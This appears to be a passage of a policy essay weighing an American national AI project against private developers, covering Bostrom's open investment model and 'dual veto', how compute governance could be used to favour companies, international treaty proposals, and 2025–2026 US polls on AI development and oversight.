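The best democratic argument for a national project is that voters can remove the people in charge of it. Congress can also investigate a public body or cut its budget. Most constitutional protections restrict what government agencies may do to people, but not what private companies may do.

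The present system is hard to defend on these grounds. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, a private company would probably build the first superintelligence with minimal public oversight. Perhaps one to ten people would then control it.

A stock market listing doesn't necessarily give the public much control. In one version of Bostrom's proposal, a company has three kinds of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If the founders held 1% of the shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else had one vote per share, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

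Public ownership doesn't guarantee public oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and they received very little information. Vice President Harry Truman learned about it only after Roosevelt's death made him president. The government would probably classify much of a national AI project too.

Elections may also come too late. In the AI Futures Project's example, the 18 months between the Automated Coder and AI that dominates top human experts could fall entirely between two federal elections. A hold of several years would give voters more time to react, so accountability to voters is a better argument for a project that stops than for one that races.

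Voters can also control AI companies without owning them, by electing the people who write the rules and appoint the regulators. Public ownership adds control over what a developer builds within those rules. That control could be useful if the public wanted more medical research, for example, but a hold doesn't require public ownership.

Ownership could weaken a government's willingness to hold. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed making the largest American AI companies transfer half their shares to a public fund, which he estimated would be worth about $7 trillion. The money would help people who lost their jobs to AI, among other uses. Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier* reports that critics, including some who want stricter AI regulation, fear that the government would have a financial reason to favour the companies. If a hold cut the value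 of the shares by a third, the fund would lose about $2.3 trillion. A government that only regulated the companies would lose much less, in tax revenue.

### Two vetoes or one

Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to spread power without a public project. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. Legal protections would make it difficult for any government to seize the companies. Bostrom thinks the present system already roughly resembles this.

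Bostrom argues that keeping AI developers independent of the government creates a "dual veto". The company can refuse to build or release a model, and the government can forbid it. In a state project, the government makes both decisions. If a president wanted a model that would help him spy on political opponents, he could replace a project director who objected. He would find it harder to replace the management of an independent company, whose shareholders and lawyers could resist publicly.

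A company's veto is most effective, however, when it has no competitors, because its refusal doesn't stop other companies from agreeing. If a president asked five companies to build such a model, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refused would be only 33%. But the companies that refused could warn the public, and they would have the experts and models to investigate any that agreed. Bostrom doesn't take a position on whether one company or several would be better.

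Either way, the company's veto would protect people mainly against misuse by the government. A hold depends on the government's veto, because companies under competitive pressure can't be relied on to refuse.

The company's veto might also weaken as AI became more important. Bostrom points out that the U.S. government already has a lot of influence over private defence companies, as their main customer and through security clearances and on-site staff. He thinks very fast AI progress might require an unusually close relationship between the developer and the government. A company in that position might struggle to refuse a request from the president, even if it were formally independent.

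### The power to withhold chips

Compute governance also gives power to whoever controls the chips, who can deny them to a company or country they dislike. Bostrom describes how a government could help one company by restricting competitors' access to advanced chips, refusing them licences, and using state influence over the chip supply chain to hold back foreign rivals. He presents this as an option for people who want only one AGI company, so it isn't evidence that any government has done it. Still, the same tools that enforce a hold on separate companies could be used to eliminate all but one of them.

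A government could also favour a company less openly. Inspectors might approve that company's training plan in a month but spend seven months questioning a competitor's. The competitor's extra six months would be almost as long as the current American lead over China. Each question might seem reasonable, so the competitor would struggle to prove bias.

The AI Futures Project argues that a uniform limit on compute is harder to abuse than a judgement about each company's risk. A company might bribe officials to ignore a violation, but investigators could prove the violation by comparing the company's records with the limit. If an assessor declared a favoured company safe, bias would be much harder to prove.

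There is good reason to prefer simple limits, but even a uniform cap can affect companies very differently. Under a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, a company that already used most of its chips to serve customers might barely have to change. A startup with no customers would have to find another use for 85% of its chips. Officials who wanted to hurt the startup could choose a percentage that suited its competitors and audit the startup more often.

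Random audits and published reasons for each decision would make this kind of favouritism easier to detect. A company could also appeal to a court, but a hold on a training run has to stay in force during the appeal, so even a company that won might lose months to its competitors.

A rule could limit the damage by making the regulator pause every company's runs of the same kind whenever it paused one company's run. Officials then couldn't use a pause to put one company behind the others. But several careful companies would have to wait because of a problem at another.

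A complete hold leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case licences, because it applies equally to everyone until officials grant exceptions or decide who may resume.

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could help an authoritarian government. It would concentrate chips in monitored data centres and give governments information about training runs. It would also involve tracking the thousands or tens of thousands of researchers they estimate are capable of advancing AI. To reduce the risk of abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and controls shared among several countries.

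Supporters of a chip register mainly argue that the alternative is worse, since an aligned superintelligence might give its owners enough economic and military power to rule permanently. This argument is persuasive against an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't show that a chip register is safer than a national project.

The better argument for compute governance is that a government running a national project would also need to control other people's chips. It would then have the powers of both a regulator and a monopoly developer.

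### Countries outside the US and China

A domestic American hold would affect foreign customers and investors who had no vote on it. An international hold could affect nearly everyone, but only about a fifth of the world's people live in the US and China. The main proposals differ widely in how much influence they give other countries.

| Arrangement | Say in decisions | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
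| American national project | None guaranteed | Whatever the US chose to sell or share |
| Forethought's international project | Members other than the US have 48% of the votes | Access to frontier chips, and kill switches for founding members |
| Bostrom's open investment model | Shareholder votes, and regulation of AI products at home | A share of the profits, and perhaps data centres they could seize as a last resort |
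| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | The US and China begin as the only council members, but others might join | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |

Scher and colleagues want a small council so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect most countries to join once those countries understand the danger, and would impose economic sanctions on some that refused. Countries outside the agreement would also face restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Consent under the threat of sanctions is weak, but a purely voluntary treaty would let any country that stayed out build the AI that the members had agreed not to build.

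The treaty would be easier to justify if the countries it pressured could challenge decisions that affected them. They would also need a guarantee that the US and China couldn't cut off their permitted AI services during an unrelated dispute. Countries essential to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, could demand these protections in return for their cooperation. Scher and colleagues say the council might admit states with this kind of leverage, but most countries have none.

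Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer to the rest of the world than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the global coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shareholdings is about 0.90 to 0.92.

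Foreigners can already buy shares in several of the companies that develop AI, which counts somewhat in favour of keeping the companies separate. The advantage is small, and owning shares doesn't always bring influence. Three large asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in the biggest American listed companies. People too poor to buy shares would have no direct say whether or not the companies stay separate, although a government could invest on their behalf.

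### What Americans say they want

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

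The answer options offered affect these figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share for "too quickly" in February, at 63%. But Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose, and only 19% said "at about the right pace". Excluding those who were unsure, "too quickly" would have been 75%, so the two polls don't show that concern stayed the same.

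The AP-NORC results don't favour either route. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a merger, a limit on compute, or just better protection for workers without any hold. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the US had to develop it faster than China. A hold that gave up the American lead might be much less popular than a general wish to slow down suggests.

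Americans don't seem to trust anyone very much to run either system. In a May CBS News poll, 78% said AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to "give themselves more power", and about two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use (CBS News, 2026, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*). In the October AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue.

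Voters are also divided over who should oversee AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 28% of registered voters preferred the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. That is mildly discouraging for a national project run from the White House, though the question was about oversight, not ownership. An international hold would divide people too. In May 2026, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* found that 51% wanted the US to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently, with a margin of error of 3 points.

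Some polls have asked about policies closer to the two routes. In June, 81% of the 1,690 adults surveyed by Verasight (2026) supported letting the federal government block the release of any AI system it considered risky. That resembles licensing, but a company could comply and still train and use a dangerous model internally. In the same survey, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, and support was still 64% when the question mentioned Sanders. The fund would give the public a large stake in the companies without merging them.

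The poll question closest to nationalization comes from a September survey of Democratic voters. *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026), written by the advocate of public ownership who commissioned the poll, reports that far more of them supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it. Even this result doesn't show support for a single project, because a government could own several developers and let them compete.
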